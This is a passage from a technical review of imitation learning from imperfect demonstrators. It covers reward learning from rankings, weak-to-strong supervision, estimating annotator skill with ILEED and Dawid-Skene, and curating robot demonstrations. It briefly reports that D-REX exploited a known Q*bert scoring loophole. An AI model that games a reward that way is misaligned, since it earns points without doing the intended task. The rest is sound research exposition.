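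D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. Its simulated running robot scored 973, compared with 188 for the best demonstration. In Q\*bert, D-REX scored more than 22,000, compared with 850, but by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Excluding Q\*bert, D-REX beat the best demonstration in the Atari games by an average of 39%.

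The same paper gives a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator:

J(best) − J(demonstrator) > d + 2e/(1 − γ)

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall. On the right, e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, d measures how far the final policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the total discounted reward is at most 100. A reward error of 0.01 then adds 2 to the right side. Improvement therefore can't be guaranteed if the demonstrator is within 2 points of the best policy, and there is much more room for a guarantee when the demonstrator is poor.

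It is hard to guarantee that reward errors will be small, however, and the artificial ranking works only if noise makes behaviour worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that this may not hold in complex tasks, and that a fixed learned reward can mislead the policy in states the demonstrations never reached. Consistent bias is another problem. If the clone always stops two centimetres short of the cup, it does so most regularly in the attempts without noise, which D-REX ranks highest. The learned reward would probably favour stopping short. A person ranking the attempts might notice the gap, but D-REX ranks them only by how much noise was added.

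#### How sure is the learned reward?

T-REX and D-REX each learn one reward function, though many would explain the same ranking. Each comparison narrows the set of candidates. In a simplified analysis with a linear reward, a random comparison halves the remaining set on average, so about seven would rule out 99% of the original candidates. As Brown, Goo and Niekum acknowledge, nobody can obtain truly random comparisons of this kind in practice, so some ambiguity usually remains.

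Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, handle the ambiguity by keeping many candidate rewards, in proportion to how well each explains the rankings. Their method, Bayesian REX, first learns a set of features of the game and then treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. Each candidate is then so quick to check that a laptop can sample 100,000 in about five minutes. To assess a policy, the method computes the policy's value under every sampled reward and reports the 5th percentile as a lower bound that should hold with 95% confidence. The motive is that good average performance is often not enough in tasks such as driving, according to *Probabilistically Safe and Correct Imitation Learning*, a project page from Good Systems at the University of Texas.

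In the shooting game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had an average predicted value of 102.5, higher than that of any trained policy in the comparison, because the learned reward included small amounts for staying alive. Its lower bound of −1,557 showed that the policy was poor, and its true score was zero. The Breakout results are more mixed.

| Policy in Breakout | Average predicted value | Lower bound | True score |
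|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest partly trained policy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Strongest partly trained policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Policy trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Policy that never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The best policy by far had the worst bound, and the policy that never played had a better bound than one that did. No demonstration had scored above 32, so the rankings gave no evidence about whether hitting the upper rows of bricks was good. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked attempt from each of the last two policies, the bounds changed to 289.1 and −13.5, which is the right order. A low bound is therefore often a reason for a person to inspect the policy, which may turn out to be good.

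The 95% figure is also reliable only if the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the learned features and the people giving the rankings make mistakes roughly as the formula assumes, rarely misjudging large differences. If they all prefer the wrong thing, more rankings will tighten the bound around the wrong reward.

### A stronger student with a weaker supervisor

Rankings add information that recordings lack, and so can a learner's earlier training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they trained a small language model on a task, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They reported how much of the performance gap the larger model, the student, recovered:

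(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's performance after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap.

With labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, a GPT-4 student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. On chess puzzles, it recovered almost nothing when the supervisor was very small. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the labels, raised recovery on language tasks to nearly 80%, but it did not help in every setting.

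The student can do this because it has already learned a great deal about language, and the labels mainly indicate which task to perform. If it trains on them too much, it also starts to fit the supervisor's errors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues observe that a student that perfectly fit unlimited labels would recover none of the gap. They also found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, and that hard-to-imitate errors did less damage. They cautioned that future systems may imitate human errors more easily than their students imitated a small model's errors.

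#### Which errors does the student copy?

Later work has mostly tried to explain what the student leaves out. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) approaches the question through complementary knowledge. A student that is 60% accurate can learn from a 70% accurate supervisor and end up at 75%, if the two know different things. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes an earlier result that puts the gain into an inequality:

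student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is how far the trained student still disagrees with the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder term. A student that fits the labels as well as its structure allows, but not completely, gains from what it fails to fit. Results of this kind often assume that the student can represent the truth. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups the explanations for incomplete fitting into greater student capacity, stronger or different regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler solutions), and stopping training early.

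Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the answer exactly for linear students trained with squared error. Such a student copies the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Jitter with no learnable pattern mostly disappears, but the student copies a constant offset of two centimetres in full because it is easy to represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two settings. The student's error is 3 in the setting where it cannot represent the largest part of the supervisors' error and 6 in the setting where it can. The student does worse than its supervisors in the second setting because it also has some error of its own. Choosing supervisors by accuracy alone can therefore pick the wrong ones.

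Under the right conditions, the student can filter out much of the supervisor's error. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that in one class of simple networks the student's error shrinks as the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error tenfold cuts the student's about a hundredfold. Other settings in the same analysis give no improvement. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) also finds a limit, since the student filters out the supervisor's random variation but cannot overcome the supervisor's structural limits on what it can express.

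*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines a supervisor with a systematic error. For example, a model may identify cows partly by the grass behind them because few of its training photographs showed cows anywhere else. If photographs of cows away from grass are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the new photographs it labels for the student, the student improves on the supervisor given enough labels. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the squared difference grows. In the paper's experiments, retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident helped when the difference was large.

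Another remedy is to discard doubtful labels before the student sees them. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, whether each of its labels is correct. In one test, on five sets of general-knowledge questions, a supervisor with 43.1% accuracy labelled data for a student that scored 73.8% before training. Training on randomly chosen labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, and training on the most trusted labels raised it to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with correct labels. Keeping only the labels on which two weak supervisors agreed gave 76.7%. The network needs some correct answers to learn from. These can come from a different set of questions, though the network worked less well when the question format also differed.

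Li and Cai proved that comparing supervisors shows how their errors differ but not what the errors have in common, which fits the modest result for agreement. If every operator stops two centimetres short, the recordings look exactly like those of accurate operators reaching for a cup two centimetres nearer, and no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases. Deciding how much weight to give each supervisor therefore requires some labels known to be correct. In Li and Cai's setting, the number of labels needed depends on the number of supervisors, not the size of the student.

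## How can a system estimate each demonstrator's skill?

Statisticians studied a version of this problem long before it arose in imitation learning. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates when several people record the same fact about a patient, they disagree, and nobody knows the true answer.

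### Annotators who answer the same question

Their model gives each annotator a table of probabilities, now usually called a confusion matrix. In *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), each column corresponds to one true answer and lists how often the annotator gives each possible answer when that one is correct. The model assumes that errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Estimation starts from a rough guess at the true answers, works out how often each person disagrees with them, uses those rates to revise the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle.

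Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time answer "no", and one who is right 95% of the time answers "yes". If both answers are equally common, the odds in favour of "yes" are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)², or about 8.4 to 1, so "yes" is more likely to be correct even though most of the annotators answered "no".

How much estimating skill improves on majority vote depends on the kinds of errors people make. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, with three labels per item. When two annotators were adversarial and people made different errors on the two classes, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1% of the true labels and majority vote recovered 79.4%. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones and errors did not depend on the class, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7% and majority vote 85.4%.

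A later model, GLAD, also accounts for each item's difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives GLAD's probability of a correct label as 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is larger for easier items. An annotator with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, and 55% of the time when β is 0.1.

### What is harder with demonstrations

Two operators rarely face the same state, unlike annotators, who can all look at the same photograph. A skilled operator may never get into a novice's awkward positions. Several actions may also be right, such as grasping a cup by the handle or the rim, so a disagreement doesn't show that either operator is wrong.

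*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to estimate each demonstrator's skill. In its model, every demonstrator intends the best action but carries it out with random error, and the size of that error measures the person's skill. The method learns a reward function and one error size per person, which is the same in every state. It ranked ten simulated demonstrators correctly and estimated their error sizes fairly well, except for the least skilled, whose demonstrations had little in common.

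### How ILEED works

In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) let the estimate of each demonstrator's skill vary with the state. Their method, ILEED, needs only demonstrations labeled by who gave them, without rewards or skill ratings.

A neural network first turns each state s into a short list of numbers, f(s), called a state embedding. Each number can be read as how much some skill matters in that state. Each demonstrator i has a list of the same length, ω_i, for how good they are at each skill. Nobody names the skills, and training sets both lists. The expertise level of person i in state s is

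ρ_i(s) = σ(f(s) · ω_i)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

The paper gives a small example with two skills, in which one demonstrator has the list (50, −1.79). In a state that needs only the first skill, with embedding (1, 0), this person's expertise is practically 1. In a state that needs only the second, it is σ(−1.79), or about 0.14. In a state with embedding (1, 1), the total is 48.21 and expertise is again practically 1, because the great strength outweighs the weakness. That won't suit every task, since an operator with a perfect grip who can't judge distance will still miss a cup.

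Expertise then determines how the person acts. With a finite set of actions A, ILEED assumes

π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / |A|

so the person follows the best policy π\* with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action at random. For continuous movements, π\* is a mixture of bell curves, and ILEED divides their variance by ρ, which spreads out the movements of less skilled people.

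Training adjusts the policy, the state embeddings and the demonstrators' lists together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If a person's choices fit the current policy badly, a lower expertise level makes those choices more probable, which reduces that person's influence on the policy. After training, the system uses only π\* to act. Setting every expertise level to 1 makes the method equivalent to ordinary behavioural cloning.

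#### Two operators disagree

Suppose the arm has four possible actions and one is best. Operator A has an expertise level of 0.9 here, and operator B has 0.3. A chooses the best action with probability 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. For B, these probabilities are 0.3 + 0.7/4 = 0.475 and 0.175.

Now A closes the gripper and B moves it forward. If closing is best, the probability of seeing both choices is 0.925 × 0.175, or about 0.162. If moving forward is best, it is 0.025 × 0.475, or about 0.012. The odds favour A's action by about 13.6 to 1, whereas cloning would count the two choices equally.

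However, ILEED has to estimate the 0.9 and the 0.3 from the same recordings, based mostly on how well people's choices agree with one another.

### How well it performed

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED did better than competing methods in 21 of the 23 settings they tested, increasing reward by 7% on average and by 60% at most. On robomimic's Square task, they added it to the recurrent network that had been the strongest cloning method there. Each figure is again an average over three training runs, and the figures for the plain recurrent network come from the original study.

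| Square recordings | Recurrent network | With ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Okay | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Better | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Okay + worse | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Better + worse | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Better + okay | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All six operators | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED helped most on recordings from two operators of supposedly equal skill, and not at all on the full set, where skill varied most. This is odd, because a method that gains by telling strong operators from weak ones should help most where skill varies most. Two people with the same label can differ, as Guo and colleagues found for the "worse" pair, and three runs leave a lot of room for chance. Still, some of the gain may be unrelated to skill, since the extra parameter that widens the bell curves could simply make training easier.

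A simulated test raises the same doubt. In a small grid world with obstacles, ten demonstrators each followed a trained policy either 99% or 1% of the time and otherwise moved at random. When only one of the ten was competent, ILEED scored 0.91 out of a possible 1 and cloning scored 0.18. But ILEED also beat cloning, by 0.94 to 0.63, when all ten were competent and there were no differences in skill to estimate.

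In the chess test, Beliaev and colleagues sorted Lichess players into five groups by rating and treated each group as one demonstrator. Using only king-and-pawn endgames, ILEED ranked the groups correctly, with estimated expertise levels of 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329, although the top two were almost tied. These levels are relative to the policy ILEED learned, which played poorly. It lost the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move, compared with 4.00 for cloning and 12.30 for random moves.

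#### Does expertise need to vary by state?

All of those results used one expertise level per person. Beliaev and colleagues found that letting expertise vary by state did not improve results in these tests, so the evidence for this feature, ILEED's most distinctive, comes from a single simulated experiment. The experiment placed three small tasks in a row (unlocking doors, crossing a gap in a strip of lava, and walking to a goal), and each task had one demonstrator who was an expert at it. On the other tasks, the demonstrators followed the trained policy with probability β and otherwise acted at random.

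With β at 0.01, ILEED scored 0.70, the best demonstrator 0.44, and cloning 0.10. ILEED's score fell to 0.19 without the state embeddings and to 0.10 without the demonstrators' identities, so it needed both. Abreu and colleagues studied the same skill selection, except that here nobody demonstrates more often where they are good. ILEED's advantage over the best demonstrator disappeared as the demonstrators improved. At β = 0.5, the best demonstrator scored 0.90 and ILEED 0.86.

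### A hesitant expert or a less skilled one?

Even with unlimited data, several combinations of policy and skill can explain the same recordings equally well. In the version above, the best policy always closes the gripper, and operators A and B have expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.3. If the best policy instead closed the gripper 92.5% of the time and took each other action 2.5% of the time, A followed it exactly, and B had an expertise level of one third, A would still close the gripper 92.5% of the time and B 47.5%. The data determine the ratio between the two expertise levels, which is three to one in both versions, but not the levels themselves.

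This is an identifiability problem, meaning that the model's parameters have no unique solution. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy is unique under some conditions. The true state embeddings must be known, the policy must be among those the learner considers (realizability), and every demonstrator must have some chance of visiting every state. In addition, each state's embedding must be a combination of others,

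f(s₀) = α₁f(s₁) + … + α_r f(s_r)

and no set of constants C₀, …, C_r, with C₀ different from 1, may satisfy the following for every demonstrator i:

σ⁻¹(ρ_i(s₀)/C₀) = α₁σ⁻¹(ρ_i(s₁)/C₁) + … + α_r σ⁻¹(ρ_i(s_r)/C_r)

C_k is the factor by which everyone's estimated expertise in state s_k is off under a rival explanation. It is 0.9 in the example with A and B. If every state needed its own skill, the model could lower everyone's expertise in one state without changing the others. When states share skills, a change in one forces changes in others, which may not fit the recordings. Each additional demonstrator adds another equation that a rival explanation has to satisfy.

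The theorem assumes the embeddings are known, but in practice ILEED has to learn them. The condition also fails when each person has a single expertise level, as in most of the experiments, because the same factor in every state then satisfies the equations.

How much this matters depends on how the imitator chooses its actions. Uniform noise never changes which action is most probable, so an imitator that always takes the most probable action behaves the same under either explanation. An imitator meant to preserve the variety in an expert's choices, such as the travel agent's, could vary its actions too little or too much.

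### When the less skilled share a habit

A worse failure comes from assuming that unskilled people err at random. Suppose there are four ways to grasp a cup, and only the handle is right. One operator always takes the handle and four always take the rim. If the handle is best, the model must put the four operators' expertise near zero, meaning they guess. The probability that all four guess the rim is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. If the rim is best, the four are experts and only the fifth operator is guessing, with a 1 in 4 probability of choosing the handle. One grasp from each person therefore favours the rim by 64 to 1, and a second round raises that to 4,096 to 1.

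If the four had grasped at random, the model would have identified the careful operator easily. Consistency is what earns them credit.

Knowing people's skill from other states helps, but the model can still favor the rim. Suppose it has already fixed the careful operator's expertise at 0.9 and the other four operators' at 0.3. The careful operator's choice then favors the handle by a factor of 0.925/0.025 = 37, while each of the other four choices favors the rim by a factor of 0.475/0.175, or about 2.7. Multiplied together, those four choices favor the rim by a factor of about 54, which outweighs the 37. If expertise can vary by state, the model can also infer that the four are weak elsewhere but excellent with cups.

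Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness, because it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) considers three language models used as annotators, two of which share much of their training data and so tend to make the same mistakes. A method that assumes independence counts agreement between those two as two separate pieces of evidence, so it can pick the wrong label even when its error rates for each annotator are correct.

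#### Biased individuals

Two of ILEED's developers later tested demonstrators who err consistently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) introduces IRLEED, which models each demonstrator as having a distorted version of the true reward and a precision that controls how reliably they act on it. In a simulated spacecraft landing with noisy but unbiased demonstrators, ILEED earned 1.06 times the best demonstrator's reward. When the demonstrators were biased but not noisy, ILEED earned 0.85 times the best demonstrator's reward and IRLEED earned 1.14 times.

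That result supports the worry about the noise assumption, but each demonstrator in this test had a different random bias. IRLEED cannot identify a bias that all demonstrators share, because adding some amount to the common reward and subtracting it from everyone's personal distortion leaves its predictions unchanged. The training penalty on large distortions would tend to push a shared bias into the common reward.

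#### A shared bad policy

*Imitating the Imperfect* is closer to the case of the four operators. Its six simulated demonstrators all mix the same two policies, a fully trained one and a weak one saved early in training. In the harder test, they follow the fully trained policy for only 5% to 15% of their steps. The table gives the rewards in that test, where LEOS-IL is the paper's own method.

| Simulated task | Weak policy | Good policy | Cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL |
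|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 6,766 | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 15,948 | 3,754 | 3,768 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 340 | 28 | 34 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 5,639 | 437 | 605 | 2,962 |

ILEED ended up close to the weak policy in every task, as one would expect if it had mistaken the majority's habit for skill. Each trial kept the most probable of ten ILEED runs, which would not help when the wrong explanation is the more probable one. But mistaking habit for skill can't fully explain the result, because ILEED did about as badly when half of the steps came from the good policy, and so did cloning. Both learned from recordings alone, whereas LEOS-IL could also practise in the simulator.

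LEOS-IL first trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each step. If one person contributes more good steps than another, the classifier will tend to attribute good steps to the first person and weak steps to the second, which lets the method separate the two kinds. It alternates between sorting the steps and re-estimating each person's share of good ones. When the true shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004 on average. When they ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, the method ranked the demonstrators correctly, but most estimates were far too high. For example, it estimated 0.148 for an Ant demonstrator whose true share was 0.05. Later training corrected most of the mislabelled steps.

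Sorting the steps into two groups doesn't reveal which group is the good one, so the scores can come out reversed. To identify the good group, LEOS-IL relies on an expert to judge five steps correctly, though one turned out to be enough.

The method also needs a rough estimate of how much of the data is good. In the harder Ant test, where the true figure was 10%, setting the estimate to 20% cut the reward from 5,932 to 1,757. The simulated demonstrators also fit the method's assumptions perfectly because they shared a single weak policy, whereas real operators might have several different bad habits between them.

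### Judges instead of demonstrators

The same ideas have recently spread to language model training, where a reward function is learned from people's choices between two answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a loop much like Dawid and Skene's, inferring the true preference behind conflicting judgements while estimating each annotator's reliability. This is risky on subjective questions, because an annotator with an unusual but sincere opinion can look careless.

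In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026) build on Boltzmann rationality and learn each worker's competence together with the reward. In models of this kind, choices alone cannot determine the scale of competence or reward, because doubling everyone's competence and halving every difference in reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

A few methods address weaknesses in ILEED. *JABER* (2026) checks labels from human and AI annotators. When annotators agree, it considers both the possibility that the label is right and the possibility that they share a bias, and it updates both with each new judgement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets an annotator's rationality depend on the context, much as ILEED lets expertise depend on the state. It also puts confidence bounds on the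 learned reward, so a system can choose the answer with the highest lower bound. ILEED gives only a single estimate of each person's skill, and Beliaev and colleagues left the uncertainty in that estimate to future work.

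## How are poor demonstrations found and removed or given less weight?

Demonstration curation means choosing which recorded demonstrations to keep, drop or give more weight in training. It scores each recording, whereas ILEED scores the people who made them. Curation can therefore account for a skilled operator's bad attempts and a beginner's good ones, and it works even when nobody knows who recorded what. Robot developers already rely on it. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one recent project screens its data for smoothness, and another sorts recordings of T-shirt folding into quality tiers by duration.

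Evidence that a demonstration is poor can come from a person's judgement, a policy trained on the same data, the shape of the movement, or how well the trained robot performs the task.

### Confidence scores from people

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) argue in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* that judging demonstrations can be cheaper than collecting perfect ones. They give the example of basketball fans, who can recognise good play that they could not produce themselves. In their method, a judge gives a recorded step (a state and the action taken there) a confidence score, the probability that the step came from an optimal policy rather than a worse one.

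Let p(x) be how often step x appears in the recordings, r(x) its confidence score, and α the share of all steps that came from the optimal policy. Bayes' rule then gives how often x would appear if only the optimal policy had been recorded:

p_opt(x) = r(x) p(x) / α

Multiplying the weight of each step by r(x)/α therefore makes a mixed data set behave like a perfect one. The average confidence estimates α. If that average is 0.25, a step with a confidence of 0.5 counts twice as much as before, and a step with a confidence of 0.05 counts a fifth as much.

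Scoring every step would be tedious, so Wu and colleagues developed two methods that need scores for only a small part of the data. Both build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier learns to tell the imitator's steps from the demonstrator's, and the imitator is rewarded for steps that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. The first method, 2IWIL, predicts the missing scores and then runs GAIL on the reweighted data. The second, IC-GAIL, mixes the imitator's steps with non-optimal ones in the right proportion and trains the imitator until the mixture matches the whole data set, without predicting the missing scores. IC-GAIL learned more slowly but performed better in the end.

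The formula assumes that the scores are true probabilities. A judge who misperceives distance in the same way as the operator will give high confidence to grasps that stop short. Published comparisons may also overstate how well these methods work. The 2023 paper *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* had no human scores, so it used the demonstrator's normalised reward as the confidence, which is better information than most judges could give.

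### Agreement with the learner

Other methods estimate the weights without asking anyone. WGAIL (2021) calculates them from the imitator's current policy and GAIL's classifier, and updates them during training. Sasaki and Yamashina's behavioural cloning from noisy demonstrations needs only the recordings, and trains an ensemble of policies over several rounds. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) point out in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* that the method relies on most of the demonstrations being good.

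The method increasingly favours the most common action because, in each round, it weights a recorded action by the probability that the previous round's policy gave it. Suppose 60% of the recordings grasp a cup by the handle and 40% by the rim. The first policy learns those proportions. Weighting the data by them gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the handle and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the rim, so the second policy takes the handle 69% of the time. The third takes it 77% of the time. With further rounds, the figure approaches 100%, much as lowering the temperature did for the chess models.

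If the 60% were mistaken, the same procedure would remove the correct grasps. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) describes this problem for estimated confidence scores, which tend to become biased towards suboptimal demonstrations when those are the most common kind.

Disagreement among policies is also a poor guide to which demonstrations to keep. In *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) tried keeping the demonstrations on which five trained policies disagreed most. This rule did badly on recordings by novices, because the policies may agree most closely about the good demonstrations. It makes sense for deciding where to ask a person for help.

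### Smoothness and length

Inexperienced operators overshoot, correct themselves and hesitate. These habits show in the recorded movement, so they can be measured without a trained policy or a judge. *Learning from the Best* (2026) combines spectral arc length, a smoothness measure that rehabilitation clinicians use to assess patients' movements, with a second measure of the path's geometry. It scores each demonstration in under a second. Policies trained on the filtered data often matched or beat policies trained on all the demonstrations.

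Sojib and colleagues proposed an even simpler score, W. A Fourier transform splits the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast oscillations, and W is the total power across all frequencies. Corrections and tremors should add fast oscillations, so a low W should indicate a good demonstration. Scoring a data set took about 10 seconds, compared with five hours for DemInf and six for CUPID, two methods described below.

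They tested the spectral score with five older adults at a retirement facility, who taught a robot arm to open a microwave. They fine-tuned π0.5, a large pretrained robot model, separately on each person's demonstrations. Training on all the demonstrations gave an average success rate of 15%. Dropping the 40% ranked worst raised the average to 27% with DemInf and 38% with the spectral score. Each policy had 20 attempts, so the individual figures are rough, and for one participant DemInf did better, with 35% success against 15% for the spectral score.

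The score works, but probably for a different reason. Xu and colleagues applied a standard identity, Parseval's theorem, which says that total power across all frequencies is fixed by the total size of the signal. For a recording with T samples, it gives

W = T² × (average squared distance of the hand from the origin)

W does not depend on the order of the positions, so shuffling the samples would turn a smooth movement into a wild one without changing its score. The average squared distance also varies little between demonstrations of one task, so W mostly measures length, and a recording twice as long scores about four times as high. On robomimic's Square task, ranking the demonstrations by W or by length gave almost the same order (a correlation of 0.999) and selected the same 150 out of 300.

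Recording length is a fair guide to skill on that task, because the better operators took about half as long as the worse ones. A diffusion policy trained on the shortest half of the recordings succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a random half. Training on the half with the least jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) gave 77.6%. Both rates were below the 79.7% from training on all 300 recordings.

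### Predictable actions

Hejna and colleagues measure how well the state predicts the action. Their method, DemInf, uses the mutual information between states S and actions A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. H(A) is high when the data contains many different actions, and H(A | S) is low when each state leads to a consistent action. Suppose the cup is equally often on the left and on the right. An operator who always reaches towards it has H(A) = 1 bit and H(A | S) = 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 0 for an operator who reaches left or right at random, because knowing the cup's position doesn't help predict the action. It is also 0 for an operator who always reaches left, because the action never varies.

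Robot data sets are too small for most methods of estimating mutual information, so DemInf compares each step with its neighbours. It first compresses states and actions into short lists of numbers. For each step, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other step, measured on state and action together, and then counts how many steps lie within that distance by state alone and by action alone. If similar states led to different actions, the distance is large and many states fall within it, which lowers the step's score. A demonstration's score is the average over its steps.

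On robomimic's can task with camera images, filtering with DemInf raised success by more than 10% over training on all the data. On the Square task, DemInf was the only method tested that beat training on the full set. But when a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, training on the full set worked slightly better than training on the filtered half, even though half of all the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes.

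Averaging scores over whole demonstrations is important. In the better operators' Square recordings, the free movement at the start scored highest and the grasp lowest, because it is hard to predict when the gripper will close. A filter on single steps would have removed grasps and kept easy movement. Pauses can still raise a demonstration's average, since a robot that stands still is perfectly predictable. Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses first and making sure that every demonstration completes the task.

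### Tracing success back to demonstrations

None of these measures shows whether a demonstration helps the robot. The direct test is to retrain the policy without that demonstration and compare performance, but testing 300 demonstrations this way would require 300 training runs. Influence functions estimate each demonstration's effect from a single trained policy.

#### One score, worked out

Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, θ, which is the distance in centimetres from the cup at which the gripper closes. In five demonstrations, the gripper closed at 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 centimetres, and the last time it only just caught the rim. Training with squared error sets θ to the average, which is 1. When the policy is used, the closing distance varies randomly around that value with a variance of 1.

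If a demonstration at distance z were given slightly more weight in training, θ would move towards z at a rate of z − θ per unit of added weight. For the demonstration at 3 centimetres, the rate is 2. Removing one of five equally weighted demonstrations changes its weight by −1/5, so the estimated change in θ is −0.4. Retraining on the other four gives an average of 0.5, a change of −0.5, so the estimate is a little off, but it doesn't require retraining.

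Next, the robot attempts the task twice. It closes the gripper at 0 centimetres and succeeds, which counts as +1, and then at 2 centimetres and fails, which counts as −1. Raising θ makes an attempt at distance a more likely if a is above θ and less likely if it is below, at a rate of a − θ. At θ = 1, multiplying this rate by the demonstration's rate, z − 1, gives the demonstration's influence on that attempt, (a − 1)(z − 1). Multiplying the result by +1 or −1 shows whether the influence helped or hurt.

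| Demonstration | Success at 0 cm | Failure at 2 cm | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 cm | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The demonstration at 3 centimetres made the success less likely and the failure more likely, so it is removed first. The retrained policy closes the gripper at 0.5 centimetres.

#### CUPID

Agia and colleagues apply this calculation to policies with millions of parameters. The influence of a demonstrated step (s, a) on a step (s′, a′) that the robot took is

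−∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

where ∇ℓ(s, a) is the gradient of the training loss on the demonstrated step, ∇log π is the gradient of the log-probability of the robot's step, and H here is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In the example, H was 1 and the gradients were single numbers. CUPID sums the influence over every pair of steps, multiplies by +1 for a successful attempt or −1 for a failed one, and averages over the attempts. It then drops the demonstrations with the lowest scores or, given a pool of new recordings, adds those with the highest. Random projections shrink the gradients to a manageable size, but on the full data set the calculation still costs about as much as training the policy.

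The method needs test attempts, 100 in simulation and 25 on a real robot in these experiments, but none of them has to succeed. In one real task, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Demonstrators slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up and moved it in the rest. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable, and a policy trained on all the data failed every time. CUPID attributed the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on its selections succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. DemInf did not improve performance, because lifting varied more across demonstrations and so looked like poor data.

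In a second task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and to pull it vertically if another book lay on top. In the training data, horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background. When tested against a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally and the upper book fell. Curating the data with CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. All of those demonstrations were competent, so no score for a single movement could detect the problem, which was the correlation between background and pull direction across the dataset.

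#### Quality over Quantity

Lee and colleagues replace the test attempts with a small set of trusted demonstrations, usually ten. Their method scores a training step by how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient of a trusted step, so a high score means that learning from the training step also helps to reproduce the trusted one. The method leaves out H, so it needs less computation.

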